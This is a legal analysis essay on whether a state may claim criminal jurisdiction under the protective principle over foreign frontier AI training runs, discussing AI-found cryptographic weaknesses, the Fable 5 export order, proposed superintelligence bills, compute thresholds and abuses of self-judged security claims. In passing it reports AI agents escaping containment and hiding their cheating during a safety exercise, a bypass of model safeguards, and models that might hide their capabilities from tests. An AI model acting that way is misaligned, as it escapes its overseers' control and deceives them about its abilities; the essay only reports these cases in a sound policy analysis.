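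The important detail for the claiming state is that the models were unreleased. Even before a company sells a model or lets outsiders use it, the model can find flaws in the mathematics that other governments depend on to keep secrets. This supports a law aimed at training rather than sales, and it makes the danger to government functions concrete. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read once they have the means. A government that changes its encryption next year can protect its future messages, but not the ones that others have already copied.

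But the discovery is not evidence of a loss of control. As far as the companies have disclosed, the models found the weaknesses while people were testing their capabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, so the host state could present the episode as a benefit to everyone's security. The claiming state could reply that the companies approached the US government first, and that a country not allied with the United States has no assurance about what that government will do with the knowledge in the meantime. That worry is reasonable, but it turns the claim into a complaint about the host state's advantage, and the law is least helpful with such complaints.

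The secrecy also makes the December findings awkward to rely on, because the claiming state's own experts cannot examine them. They could examine an earlier case. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how the company's researchers used a model to weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. The attack shows the kind of ability at issue, but it did little harm because it affected no system in actual use.

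### How governments already treat frontier models

If governments treat frontier models as security matters, it is harder for them to deny that another state may do the same. The clearest example is the US Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026, which required Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone within hours because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality. According to him, the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

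David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards and obtain something as serious as a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the technique had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find. It also complained that the department's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

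The legal basis was disputed too. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, thought the government's authority plausible on its face. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay the Harvard Law Review published after Bloomberg printed the letter, called the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain". Commerce had cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, but had applied the order to foreigners of every nationality. It was also unclear whether someone who types a question and receives an answer has received an "export".

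Commerce withdrew the order within three weeks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attributed the decision to a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that the models would reach the wrong hands (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Soon afterwards, OpenAI initially released GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners", again at the government's request (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). The administration has since drawn up a framework for testing frontier models. The framework is officially voluntary, but the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that it amounts to licensing. In October the text was still secret, and Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

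These events give the claiming state only limited support. The United States was giving orders to an American company about models the company ran from the United States, so it had jurisdiction by territory and nationality and did not need the protective principle. It was concerned about misuse by foreigners, and it acted against finished models, not training. The June order is good evidence that a major government regards these models' capabilities as a matter of national security and will act before any harm has occurred, but it offers almost no evidence that governments regard training as a threat because of a possible loss of control.

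Officials have sometimes spoken about that danger directly. Druzin and colleagues quote Oliver Dowden, who told the UN General Assembly in 2023, as Britain's deputy prime minister, that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". If Britain were the host state, it would find it awkward to deny that the interest is vital. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, goes further in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, published by RUSI, a London defence institute. He compares the scale of the threat to that of nuclear war and wants Britain to treat superintelligence as a threat to its sovereignty and security. But he proposes a ban on British soil, followed by a coalition of states that agree to do the same, and does not propose that Britain criminalise training in other countries on its own authority.

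### Expected deaths in the claiming state

Suppose the training run adds a 0.1 per cent chance of a catastrophe that kills all 50 million people in the claiming state. The expected number of deaths is then 0.001 × 50,000,000 = 50,000. If the added chance is one in a million, the expected number is 50. These figures are illustrative and are not estimates of the real risk.

Fifty deaths is the toll of a major terrorist attack, and the protective principle already covers some acts of terrorism, as well as much smaller harms such as visa fraud. The harm is therefore large enough to support the state's claim. Even a sceptic who thinks the danger remote would agree that the loss of the whole population would be serious enough to qualify.

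The sceptic disputes the probability, which depends on the total risk of catastrophe from AI and the share of that risk that this run adds. Researchers usually argue about the total risk. The table shows the expected deaths in the claiming state for several combinations of the two.

| Total risk of catastrophe | The run adds a tenth of it | The run adds a hundredth | The run adds a thousandth |
|---|---|---|---|
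| 10% | 500,000 | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| 1% | 50,000 | 5,000 | 500 |
| 0.1% | 5,000 | 500 | 50 |

The estimated risk from a single training run varies by a factor of 10,000, and it depends as much on the run's share of the total AI risk as on the size of that total. Two experts who agree that the total risk is 10 per cent could still differ a hundredfold over the risk from a single run.

The risk that one run adds is the difference between the chance of catastrophe if the run goes ahead and the chance if it does not. If a rival company would train an equally capable model a few months later, stopping the run would remove very little of the danger. If the run would produce the first model of a new and much more dangerous kind, stopping it might remove a lot, at least for a time. The company might argue that the difference is negative, because it is more careful than its rivals and the world is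 safer if it builds such a model first. Companies have an obvious interest in believing this, but the argument is not absurd.

Expected deaths also shouldn't settle the matter alone, because an expected toll of 50 can mean 50 certain deaths or a one-in-a-million chance of 50 million, and governments treat those differently. Many activities might carry a one-in-a-million risk of a national disaster, such as research on dangerous viruses or keeping nuclear missiles on alert. If that risk were enough to justify jurisdiction, every state could claim it over laboratories and missile bases around the world. The claiming state therefore needs to defend an estimate of the probability itself, high enough to separate this run from the many remote dangers that countries tolerate from each other, before addressing how soon the harm must be expected.

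The claiming state would be poorly placed to show how much one training run adds to the risk. The best evidence would be the company's plans for the model, its tests during training, and its comparisons with earlier models. The company holds this evidence and the host state may be able to demand it, but the claiming state cannot. Conner points out that where the host is the United States, it is unclear whether the unpublished framework allows companies to share their models with other governments.

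## Whether a training run is linked closely enough to the threat

Many things that foreigners do abroad could endanger a country, but the protective principle covers only those with the right kind of link to that country. Section 412 of the Fourth Restatement, as H2O reprints it, requires conduct "directed against" the state's interests, but the company in the hypothetical case has probably never considered the claiming state.

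### What "directed against" could mean

In ordinary English, a person who directs an act against something does so on purpose. The examples in Section 412 fit that meaning, since spying on a government and forging its seal are deliberate acts. If jurisdiction requires that purpose, the claim over the training run fails on that ground alone.

Other descriptions of the principle could more easily cover acts that are not aimed at the state. The Harvard Research definition depends on the interest injured and does not mention the offender's purpose. Liss, a scholar of international criminal law, describes the link as an "effect on a vital interest of the state", which does not mention purpose either. Resar, who would also require a tie between the person and the state, writes of acts "against" the state's security or essential interests.

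The accepted cases show that the offender need not be hostile to the state. Khalje wanted a visa and a counterfeiter wants money, but a false statement or banknote interferes with a government function whatever the offender's motive. "Directed against" may therefore mean only that the offender knowingly did something that by its nature attacks a state's interest.

A training run fails even this less demanding test, because running a computation is not in itself an attack on anyone. The state would have to argue that knowingly imposing a grave risk is a close enough link. Criminal law usually calls wrongly taking a known risk recklessness.

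### Recklessness in place of aim

The Model Penal Code, a 1962 text that many US states have drawn on, defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A prosecutor would have to show that the company knew of the risk, that the risk was substantial, and that nothing justified taking it.

Knowledge would be the easiest to prove, because developers discuss the danger in public. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote of "our uncertainties about alignment", the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He concluded that companies must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight. The Hugging Face attack in July makes it even harder for developers to claim ignorance. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), over a thousand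 OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, and the models tried to hide their cheating.

The other two elements are much harder. No fixed probability makes a risk "substantial", and a small chance of an enormous harm might qualify. But taking a substantial risk is not reckless if it is justified, as when a surgeon performs a dangerous operation that the patient needs, and the company would say that its model will speed up medicine and science. It would also point out that the host state allowed the run. A court in the claiming state could disregard that permission, but it would be awkward to call the company's behaviour a gross departure from acceptable standards when the host government had accepted it.

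Some legal systems define intention more broadly, which might help the claiming state more. Under Article 25 of Russia's criminal code (in an annex filed with the International Court of Justice, 2019), a person acts with "indirect intent" if he foresees a dangerous result and does not want it, but consciously allows it or is indifferent to it. Under that definition, a developer who foresaw a catastrophe and carried on might count as having intended it.

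German law has a similar concept, but treats someone who foresaw the harm and seriously trusted that it would not happen as merely negligent. A company with a large safety team can argue that it trusted its safeguards, and that the catastrophe would kill its own staff, which suggests that they had not accepted it. Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered a similar argument in a case about a fatal street race in Berlin. In 2018 it overturned a murder verdict, partly because the trial court had not properly considered the danger to the drivers themselves. After a retrial, it upheld one driver's murder conviction in 2020. Danger to oneself is therefore relevant to intention but not conclusive.

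Even a convincing case for guilt would not settle the question of jurisdiction. A legislature can make recklessness a crime at home, but international law governs whether it may apply that crime to a foreigner abroad. International lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough even for some of the gravest offences. Cox (2021), in *Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes*, disputes the view, based largely on the judgments of international tribunals, that it is enough for war crimes under customary law. Since recklessness is disputed even for war crimes, which every state accepts are crimes, it would be bold to treat it as a settled basis for prosecuting people in an industry that their own government permits.

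An offender's aim is also useful in the established cases because it usually identifies the state with the best reason to prosecute. Someone who forges Mexican pesos, for example, has attacked Mexico's currency. But a reckless developer endangers nearly 200 states, and if recklessness were a sufficient link, each could apply its own criminal law to the same training run. One might require the company to publish its safety tests while another made publishing them a crime.

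Under the existing protective principle, recklessness alone is probably too weak a link between a training run and the threat. The claiming state can fairly reply that it would be perverse if endangering one country gave that country jurisdiction while endangering every country gave jurisdiction to none. But that is an argument for states to agree on a new rule together.

### Telling the company in advance

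The claiming state could at least warn the company by publishing its statute a year before the run and sending the directors a copy. If the directors went ahead, they would be knowingly defying the law of a country that had told them it felt threatened.

That would help with fairness, but it would not create jurisdiction. Colangelo (2011), in *Extraterritorial Jurisdiction over Dual Use Nuclear Commodity Smuggling and International Law*, explains the problem using a concept he calls geographic legality. The rule against retroactive punishment forbids a state to punish someone for an act that became a crime only later. Colangelo argues that it is just as wrong to punish someone under a law that existed at the time but did not reach the place where he acted. He quotes Kenneth Gallant, who has written a book on the subject, as saying that a law must be "applicable to the actor at the time of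 the act".

Suppose that one of the company's engineers flies to the claiming state two years after the run, and the police arrest her at the airport. The court now has power over her person, but on Colangelo's analysis it can convict her only if the state already had jurisdiction to prescribe when she was working on the model. Neither the arrest nor the letter to the directors can create that jurisdiction retroactively.

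### Laws against weapons programmes

The nearest precedents for punishing people who prepare a catastrophe abroad are laws against weapons programmes. Section 832 of Title 18 of the United States Code makes it a crime to wilfully take part in a "foreign terrorist power's" programme to build nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, or to knowingly give the programme material support. The maximum sentence is 20 years. The section applies outside the United States, and prosecutors do not have to show that the programme produced a weapon.

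This helps the claiming state because it shows a legislature acting against the development of something dangerous before anyone uses it. But "foreign terrorist power" is a narrow term that covers terrorist organisations and state sponsors of terrorism that the US government has designated. The offence also applies to people "within the United States or subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", so it is uncertain how far it reaches a foreigner with no American connection.

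Other American weapons statutes depend more explicitly on such connections. The biological weapons law applies abroad to offences committed by or against US nationals. The chemical weapons law has similar grounds and also covers offences against US government property. These laws rest at least as much on nationality and passive personality as on the protective principle.

A statute on smallpox comes closer to what an AI law would need. Section 175c of the same title forbids anyone to produce or possess the variola virus, which causes smallpox, without the US health secretary's authorisation. Offenders must know what they are doing but need not intend to make a weapon or hurt anybody, because Congress considered the virus too dangerous for private hands. A legislature might take the same view of a superintelligence. But the smallpox law still requires a link to the United States, such as an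 American offender or victim, or an effect on American commerce. There is also no agreed test for identifying a superintelligence, whereas laboratories can identify variola.

Weapons laws have international support that AI laws lack. In Resolution 1540 (2004), which binds all UN members, the UN Security Council required states to pass laws prohibiting non-state actors from developing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The resolution does not require states to prosecute foreigners for what they do in other countries. It also defines a non-state actor as one "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". If a similar resolution covered AI, a company licensed by its host government could argue that the resolution did not apply to it.

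Colangelo asked what would allow any state to prosecute the smuggling of dual-use nuclear goods, which have both peaceful and military uses. He was arguing for universal jurisdiction, not protective jurisdiction, but his point that an analogy cannot create law is relevant here. Nuclear smuggling may resemble crimes that every state can prosecute, and the resemblance may be a good reason to adopt a rule, but "either the law exists or it doesn't". He would look for an international prohibition, liability for individuals as well as states, and jurisdiction for every state. Frontier training has none of these. The protective principle's list of offences is open-ended, so analogy can support somewhat more there, but a new offence still needs support from what governments do.

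Colangelo also warns that a law against supplying dual-use goods might catch an innocent manufacturer whose product reached a bomb-maker after several resales. He would prevent this by requiring proof of intent, though he accepts that convictions would become harder to get. A state that relied on recklessness to claim jurisdiction would give up that safeguard for goods with legitimate uses, and a general-purpose AI model has far more legitimate uses than most nuclear components.

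The analogy with weapons also fails because the purposes differ. People in a weapons programme know they are making something to kill or threaten with, whereas the company is making a commercial product. Treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons had also marked out much of the weapons work as dangerous before the criminal statutes did. Alex Sobel, a British Labour MP who wants to ban superintelligence, himself distinguishes it from a weapon. In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, he writes that such a system would be "a threat actor in its own right", dangerous even to the country that built it, rather than a weapon a country could wield.

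If Sobel is right, piracy may be a better comparison than weapons. Colangelo points out that piracy was not an especially horrible crime, and that governments licensed privateers to do much the same thing. States made piracy punishable everywhere because pirates endangered all states indiscriminately and answered to none. An uncontrolled AI would fit that description well, but a licensed company with a known address would not.

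### The British superintelligence bill

Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in September 2026. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted it with the help of Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The bill is unlikely to become law. More than 70 members of both houses asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, but the government called it the wrong approach (Stan 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Ministers were considering narrower measures against national security risks (Figueiredo 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

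ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* is the most detailed attempt so far to write the kind of offence that the claiming state would need. It defines a banned system as one that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" through its ability to neutralise, evade or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This is close to the language of the protective principle, which is concerned with state security and the working of government. A claiming state could replace the United Kingdom's name with its own and have a definition that identified the interest it wanted to protect.

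Section 7 creates two development offences. A person commits the first by intentionally engaging in activities designed to develop such a system or to help others develop one. Good intentions are no defence. The second covers activities carried out with "reckless disregard" for the risk of developing one. The risk must have been substantial, and the person must have ignored it or gone ahead despite it when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have.

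For both offences, the state of mind required would be recklessness about producing a system with the listed abilities. A prosecutor would not have to prove that the developer wanted to damage British security, or even that he was reckless about damaging it. The draft resembles the law on counterfeiting tools in this respect, and it would remove part of the claiming state's difficulty over aim. A company that openly says it is trying to build a superintelligence could hardly deny that it intends to make one.

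But the recklessness offence is also very wide. Under section 8, a court presumes a substantial risk whenever someone's work has led to a material improvement in a "precursor skill". Those skills include breaking into computer systems without human direction, manipulating people into harmful acts, and acquiring money. Developers regularly release models that are better at cyberattacks than earlier ones, so the presumption could apply to much of the industry's ordinary work. The prosecutor would still have to show that a reasonable developer would have stopped. Precautions count in a developer's favour only if they prevent such a system from being created, so measures that manage its risks afterwards don't count.

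Other provisions make it a crime to deploy or operate a banned system, to ignore prescribed precautions without a reasonable excuse, or to intentionally pursue automated AI research. The maximum sentence for developing a banned system is life imprisonment. A company would face a fine of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and the court would have to order the model's weights to be forfeited and, normally, destroyed.

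None of this would apply to the hypothetical training run. Under section 38, nobody commits any of the offences solely through activities "carried out wholly outside the United Kingdom". A run counts as carried out in the United Kingdom if a substantial part of its technical, computational, operational or organisational steps happens there. An executive in California who directed a training run in Manchester could therefore be guilty, and so might a company that trained its model in Norway but did much of the engineering in London. Both cases rely on a broad form of territorial jurisdiction, not on the protective principle.

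The draft does deal with foreign development in other ways. Ministers would have to prepare plans for a dangerous system under development "within or outside" the country, including how to coordinate the armed forces and intelligence services. They would also have to seek a worldwide ban by treaty. Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* describes the bill as aimed at development in the UK "and beyond", which is accurate for its diplomacy but not for its criminal offences.

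People who believe that a foreign superintelligence could destroy Britain have thus proposed a law that would not apply to the foreign developer. This doesn't prove that they think international law forbids anything more, as they may have wanted a bill that members of parliament would support. A campaign group's draft also doesn't count as state practice. Still, the claiming state could not cite the bill as a precedent for regulating conduct abroad, though it could borrow most of the text.

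An American proposal follows a similar pattern. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, as well as AI able to disempower humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". It proposes up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. For the rest of the world, their summary proposes international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls.

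### Foreseeable harm as the link

An Oxford proposal would reach foreign developers more directly. In *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024) reported on a meeting of experts about a frontier AI law that the British government was then preparing. They suggested that the law should cover any company whose AI system could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the country. Britain would rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where it could, and keep this provision as a backstop for emergencies.

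A prosecutor or regulator has to prove less under this wording than under the recklessness offence. Harm can be foreseeable even if the company never thought about it, so they do not need to show what the directors knew. The words "could have" would also let Britain act before any damage occurred. Both features would suit a government worried about a training run still in progress.

As a basis for jurisdiction, however, the clause looks more like an extended effects principle than the protective principle. It covers any substantial harm, including harm to consumers or businesses, not only harm to security or government functions. That makes sense for Britain, where foreign AI companies have many users. In the hypothetical case, the claiming state has no such dealings with the company and would be stretching the clause to its limit. It would have to call a disputed chance of catastrophe a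 "foreseeable" effect, and the host state would answer that almost anything is foreseeable if a very small probability is enough.

The claiming state could narrow the clause by replacing "harmful effects" with "serious damage to the security of the state", as in the ControlAI draft, and by requiring recklessness instead of foreseeability. This would give it a clearer claim under the protective principle, but it would have to prove more. The Oxford proposal itself warns the government against asserting too much power outside its jurisdiction.

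### Computing power, capability or danger

Any such offence must specify which training runs it covers. A legislature could define them by the amount of computation used, by what the model can do, or by the danger the model poses.

| The offence depends on | What the company knows before training | Link to the state's security | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Whether the run will cross the line | Indirect | Efficient training can produce a dangerous model below the line |
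| Capability | A forecast of what the model will be able to do | Closer, if the law names abilities such as cyberattack | Tests come late and can miss abilities |
| Danger | Very little for certain | Direct | Vague, and experts disagree |

A computing threshold gives companies the clearest warning. Many laws and proposals use 10²⁶ operations. A 2023 American executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, used that figure for reporting duties, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses it too. A company would need about 24,000 chips to perform 10²⁶ operations in four months, assuming that each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second. It would therefore know long before it started a training run whether the run was going to cross the threshold.

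But a company may not need to cross the 10²⁶ threshold. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken under 10²⁶ operations. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the figure covers the later stages of training as well as the first. The post called this bad news for international agreements that depend on verifying computing power. A reply noted that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more. Even so, an offence that began at 10²⁶ operations would have missed most of the models that one of the leading companies released in 2026.

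The claiming state could choose a lower number. The European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth as many. But a lower threshold also covers more models that endanger nobody, and it goes out of date as methods improve. If, for example, the computation needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. A number of operations is also only a sign of possible danger, and a foreign court might reasonably question whether exceeding it shows that the training was directed against anyone.

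A capability threshold is closer to the threat, especially if the statute names abilities that matter to a government. A general definition is less useful. Under the one Sanders and Casar propose, a prosecutor could argue that models already on sale match human performance across a broad range of tasks. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that Casar also highlighted a ban on systems with "precursor characteristics", including the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify their own functions. Many existing models can deceive people to some extent, so a court would need to know how much deception counts.

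Capabilities are also hard to measure early enough. The British government's AI Security Institute compared how much computation AI agents needed to complete 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks. Longer tasks needed more, so a test with a fixed limit on computation is most likely to stop an agent on the longest tasks, which can make a model look weaker than it is. A developer that wanted to stay below a legal threshold would have a reason to keep that limit low.

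Kaplan discusses pretraining loss, which a company can measure during the run itself. It shows how well a model predicts text at the end of its first stage of training, and researchers use it to forecast how strong the model will be. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on loss and not cross each one until they can better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but warns that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code. Loss also poses a problem for a prosecutor abroad, because only the company can see the number.

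A threshold based on danger, like the one in the ControlAI draft, has the most direct link to the state's security but gives companies the least warning of what is banned. A company cannot be sure before training whether its model will be able to overpower a government, and experts would disagree afterwards. Colangelo notes that a criminal law can be too vague to give fair notice, and this one would be open to that objection in any country with a similar rule against vague laws. The ControlAI draft reduces the problem by combining three measures. It defines the banned system by its danger, uses improvements in named skills to help prove recklessness, and has the authorities monitor computing power without making it an element of the offence.

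The claiming state could narrow the offence further, to continuing a run after the developer's own tests have shown specified dangerous abilities, unless specified safeguards are in place. A developer who carried on would know a good deal about what it was making, and would be easier to compare with a forger who knows that his banknotes are false. A court that reads "directed against" as requiring aim would still reject the case. An offence this narrow would spare most ordinary AI research, but it might apply too late. In a four-month run, the test results might arrive in the last week, or only after the model had learned to hide what it could do.

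## Who decides what is vital, and how that power has been abused

However narrowly a legislature drafts an AI offence, somebody has to decide whether the conduct threatens a vital interest. In the hypothetical case, the claiming state would decide this itself. Lawyers call a rule self-judging when the state relying on it also decides whether its conditions are met. If the protective principle is self-judging, the claiming state needs hardly any evidence about loss of control, because its parliament can declare that foreign training runs endanger the nation and nobody may contradict it. Other parliaments could then make the same declaration about newspapers, churches or banks.

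### The case for letting each state decide

The idea that each state decides for itself which interests to protect dates back to at least 1913, when the German writer Traub, quoted in Harvard Research, argued that a state's criminal law extends as far as its legal interests, "which it alone is entitled to determine". Ryngaert, quoted by Resar, takes a similar view of the law today, writing that international law essentially leaves states to define national security for themselves. Arnell, in the doctoral thesis *International Jurisdiction and Crime* (1998), calls the protected interests "fluid and, in general, viewed subjectively".

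There are sensible reasons for this. Countries are vulnerable in different ways, and one that gets most of its drinking water from a single desalination plant has an interest its neighbours may not share. There is also usually no court to ask, and a government that had to persuade other governments first might act too late.

Harvard Research argued that appeals to sovereignty alone did little to justify the protective principle and could hardly support a treaty meant to define jurisdiction. If each state sets its own limit, other states have no limit they can rely on.

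Much of the disagreement comes from failing to separate the question of which interests are vital from the question of whether particular conduct threatens them. A state could have wide freedom to decide the first and very little to decide the second. Only the second is in dispute for the training run, and whether the run endangers the country is a question of fact that outsiders can examine as well as the claiming state can.

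### What tribunals have checked

International tribunals have been reluctant to take a government's word on security. The best-known rulings concern treaties with an exception for a state's "essential security interests".

In the early 1980s the United States mined Nicaragua's harbours and attacked its oil installations, and in May 1985 it imposed a trade embargo. A 1956 treaty between the two countries allowed measures "necessary to protect" a party's essential security interests. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that it could decide for itself whether the measures were necessary, because the treaty referred to what was necessary, not to what a party considered necessary. It asked whether the risk to American security was reasonable, and whether the measures were necessary or merely useful. The attacks and the embargo both failed this test.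 President Reagan had declared Nicaragua's policies a threat to national security, but the United States had been criticising the same policies for four years, and the court saw no evidence that they had become a threat in May 1985.

The same court was even stricter in *Oil Platforms* (2003). The US Navy had destroyed Iranian platforms in the Persian Gulf in 1987 and 1988, after a missile hit a tanker flying the American flag and a mine damaged an American warship. The United States relied on a similar clause in a 1955 treaty and asked the judges to allow it some discretion. They refused, because the rule that force in self-defence must be necessary is "strict and objective". They examined who had fired the missile and laid the mine, and found the evidence against Iran insufficient. They also noted that the United States had never complained to Iran about military activity on the platforms,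 which suggested that it had not thought it necessary to destroy them. The court still rejected Iran's claim, on a separate point about trade.

The world trade rules give governments more discretion, because they allow action that a state "considers necessary" for its security. After restricting Ukrainian goods crossing its territory on their way to Central Asia, Russia relied on this wording to argue that a World Trade Organization panel could not review the matter. In *Russia: Traffic in Transit* (2019), the panel disagreed and decided for itself whether there was a war or other emergency in international relations. It found that the conflict between the two countries qualified. It let Russia define its own security interests, provided that it did so in good faith, and asked only whether the restrictions could plausibly protect them. Russia won, but the panel warned that a government may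 not relabel ordinary trade interests as security interests. Resar notes that the United States rejects even this light review.

These rulings carry over to the protective principle only in part. Each tribunal was interpreting a clause that both governments had accepted, and both had agreed to let it decide the dispute. The protective principle has no authoritative text, so judges have no word such as "necessary" or "considers" to interpret, and the host state may have no court to go to. The treaty exceptions also differ in effect, because they excuse a state from a promise, such as one to let goods through, whereas the protective principle extends a state's criminal law to people in another country.

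That difference is a reason for stricter review. But the claiming state's own courts would probably hear the case first, and national courts tend to defer on security, as the First Circuit did to Congress over drug smuggling.

The rulings still suggest how an outside tribunal might reason. The claim about the training run would probably pass the trade panel's test, since it is at least plausible that prosecuting developers would discourage dangerous runs. It would be hard to defend under the *Nicaragua* test, because the claiming state would have to show that prosecution was necessary. That is difficult to show if a rival would soon train a similar model.

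### Convictions that few lawyers would defend

Governments have made alarming use of their freedom to define their own interests. In 1890 Germany convicted a French citizen of sedition for shouting "Vive la France" while standing in France. According to Resar, the court reasoned partly that people in Germany could hear the shout, so the case also involved a weak form of territorial jurisdiction.

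During the Second World War, a court in Nazi Germany convicted a Jewish foreigner of having sex with a German woman in Czechoslovakia, holding that this threatened the "racial purity of the German nation". A few years later, communist Czechoslovakia convicted an American who had worked as a broadcaster for Radio Free Europe, a US-funded station that transmitted to communist countries. Resar points out that a prosecutor relying on the protective principle in such a case need not prove that anyone in the country could receive the programme.

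Eastern Bloc governments went on to claim jurisdiction to protect each other. The Soviet Union claimed it over acts that harmed the security of any communist state, on the theory that a threat to one ally threatened all of them. Western courts occasionally reasoned the same way. In 1958 Bavaria's highest court upheld a conviction for revealing, in a foreign country, secrets about allied forces stationed in West Germany. That decision is easier to defend, because the forces were protecting West Germany. But if the theory applied to AI, a great power could prosecute a foreign developer on behalf of an ally that had never complained.

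Democracies such as the United States have stretched the idea of security too. American laws against supporting terrorist organisations, which the United States has defended under the protective principle, apply even to people who train a listed group to settle disputes peacefully or petition the United Nations. Russia more recently brought criminal charges against the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court and one of its judges after the court issued a warrant for President Putin. In *Extraterritoriality's Empire*, Criddle (2024) describes this as using a criminal code to intimidate foreign officials.

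In most of these cases the defendant had expressed an opinion or done a job that was lawful where he did it. Whether this was a threat depended on how the government saw the country, for example as a racially pure nation or as part of a socialist camp. Once a court accepted that view, it had no further facts to check.

### Article 38 of Hong Kong's security law

The most important modern example is the National Security Law that China's legislature imposed on Hong Kong on 30 June 2020, after a year of mass protests. The law punishes secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces with up to life imprisonment. Article 38 extends it to offences committed against Hong Kong "from outside the Region by a person who is not a permanent resident". The article applies even if the conduct has no effect in Hong Kong and is legal where it takes place.

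Article 38 requires the offence to be "against" Hong Kong, much as the Fourth Restatement requires conduct "directed against" the state. This requirement has done little to restrain the authorities, because they treat campaigning abroad for sanctions or independence as an attack on the city. A month after the law took effect, Samuel Chu, an American citizen living in Los Angeles, learned from the news that he was wanted. He had last visited Hong Kong in 2019, before the law existed.

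Chinese officials defend Article 38 expressly under the protective principle, and Resar collects their arguments. A Chinese consulate in New Zealand called the article consistent with international law and with the criminal codes of many countries. Teresa Cheng, then Hong Kong's justice secretary, said it protected "national sovereignty, unity and territorial integrity". Huang Feng, a law professor, told an official forum that a state could punish such conduct whether or not local law did. Two other Chinese academics, Lam and Qin, argued that states are entitled to decide which interests they regard as vital.

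Much of this is orthodox, because the principle does not depend on local criminal law or on effects inside the state. But the Harvard draft's exception for guaranteed liberties would protect most of what the exiles have said and done in the United States. The more radical part of the Chinese argument is that no other state may question which interests China counts as vital.

The HKSAR Government (2026) repeated its defence on 23 October 2026, when it rejected a British report on Hong Kong. It said every sovereign state has an "inherent right" to pass national security laws, and counted at least 14 such laws in Britain. It also told Britain to stop its "long-arm jurisdiction". The complaint about double standards has some force, since Britain had pushed a new security bill through Parliament within a month that summer. But a right to pass security laws does not settle whether they may apply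 to an American in Los Angeles. The complaint that a British report amounts to long-arm jurisdiction is weak, because Hong Kong's government itself offers money for the arrest of people living in Britain.

Hong Kong's police began offering those rewards in July 2023, with HK$1 million (about US$128,000) for each of eight exiles. They added five people that December, including Joey Siu, an American citizen, and six more in December 2024. In July 2025 they added another 15, at HK$200,000 each, over an unofficial "Hong Kong Parliament" organised abroad, bringing the total to 34. Earlier that year they had charged the father of Anna Kwok, one of the wanted activists, with trying to deal with her money. By July 2026 a "bounty wall" in a Hong Kong museum exhibition included Australians, according to *These Australians appear on the "bounty wall"* (al-Karmi, 2026, in Arabic).

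Article 38 cannot authorise arrests abroad, but a government that has declared people in other countries criminals has a reason to monitor them. In June 2026 two Chinese-British dual nationals went to prison for spying on exiled Hong Kong dissidents (Euronews' *Two Chinese-British dual nationals jailed in dissident spying case* (2026)).

Hong Kong also hosted Interpol's general assembly at the end of November. The city's leader, John Lee, used the opening to promote "proactive disruption" through international policing. Tatlow and Feng (2026), in *Hong Kong becomes China's security "super-connector"*, call such ideas deeply threatening to people who have fled China, though they expect some ordinary criminals to worry too.

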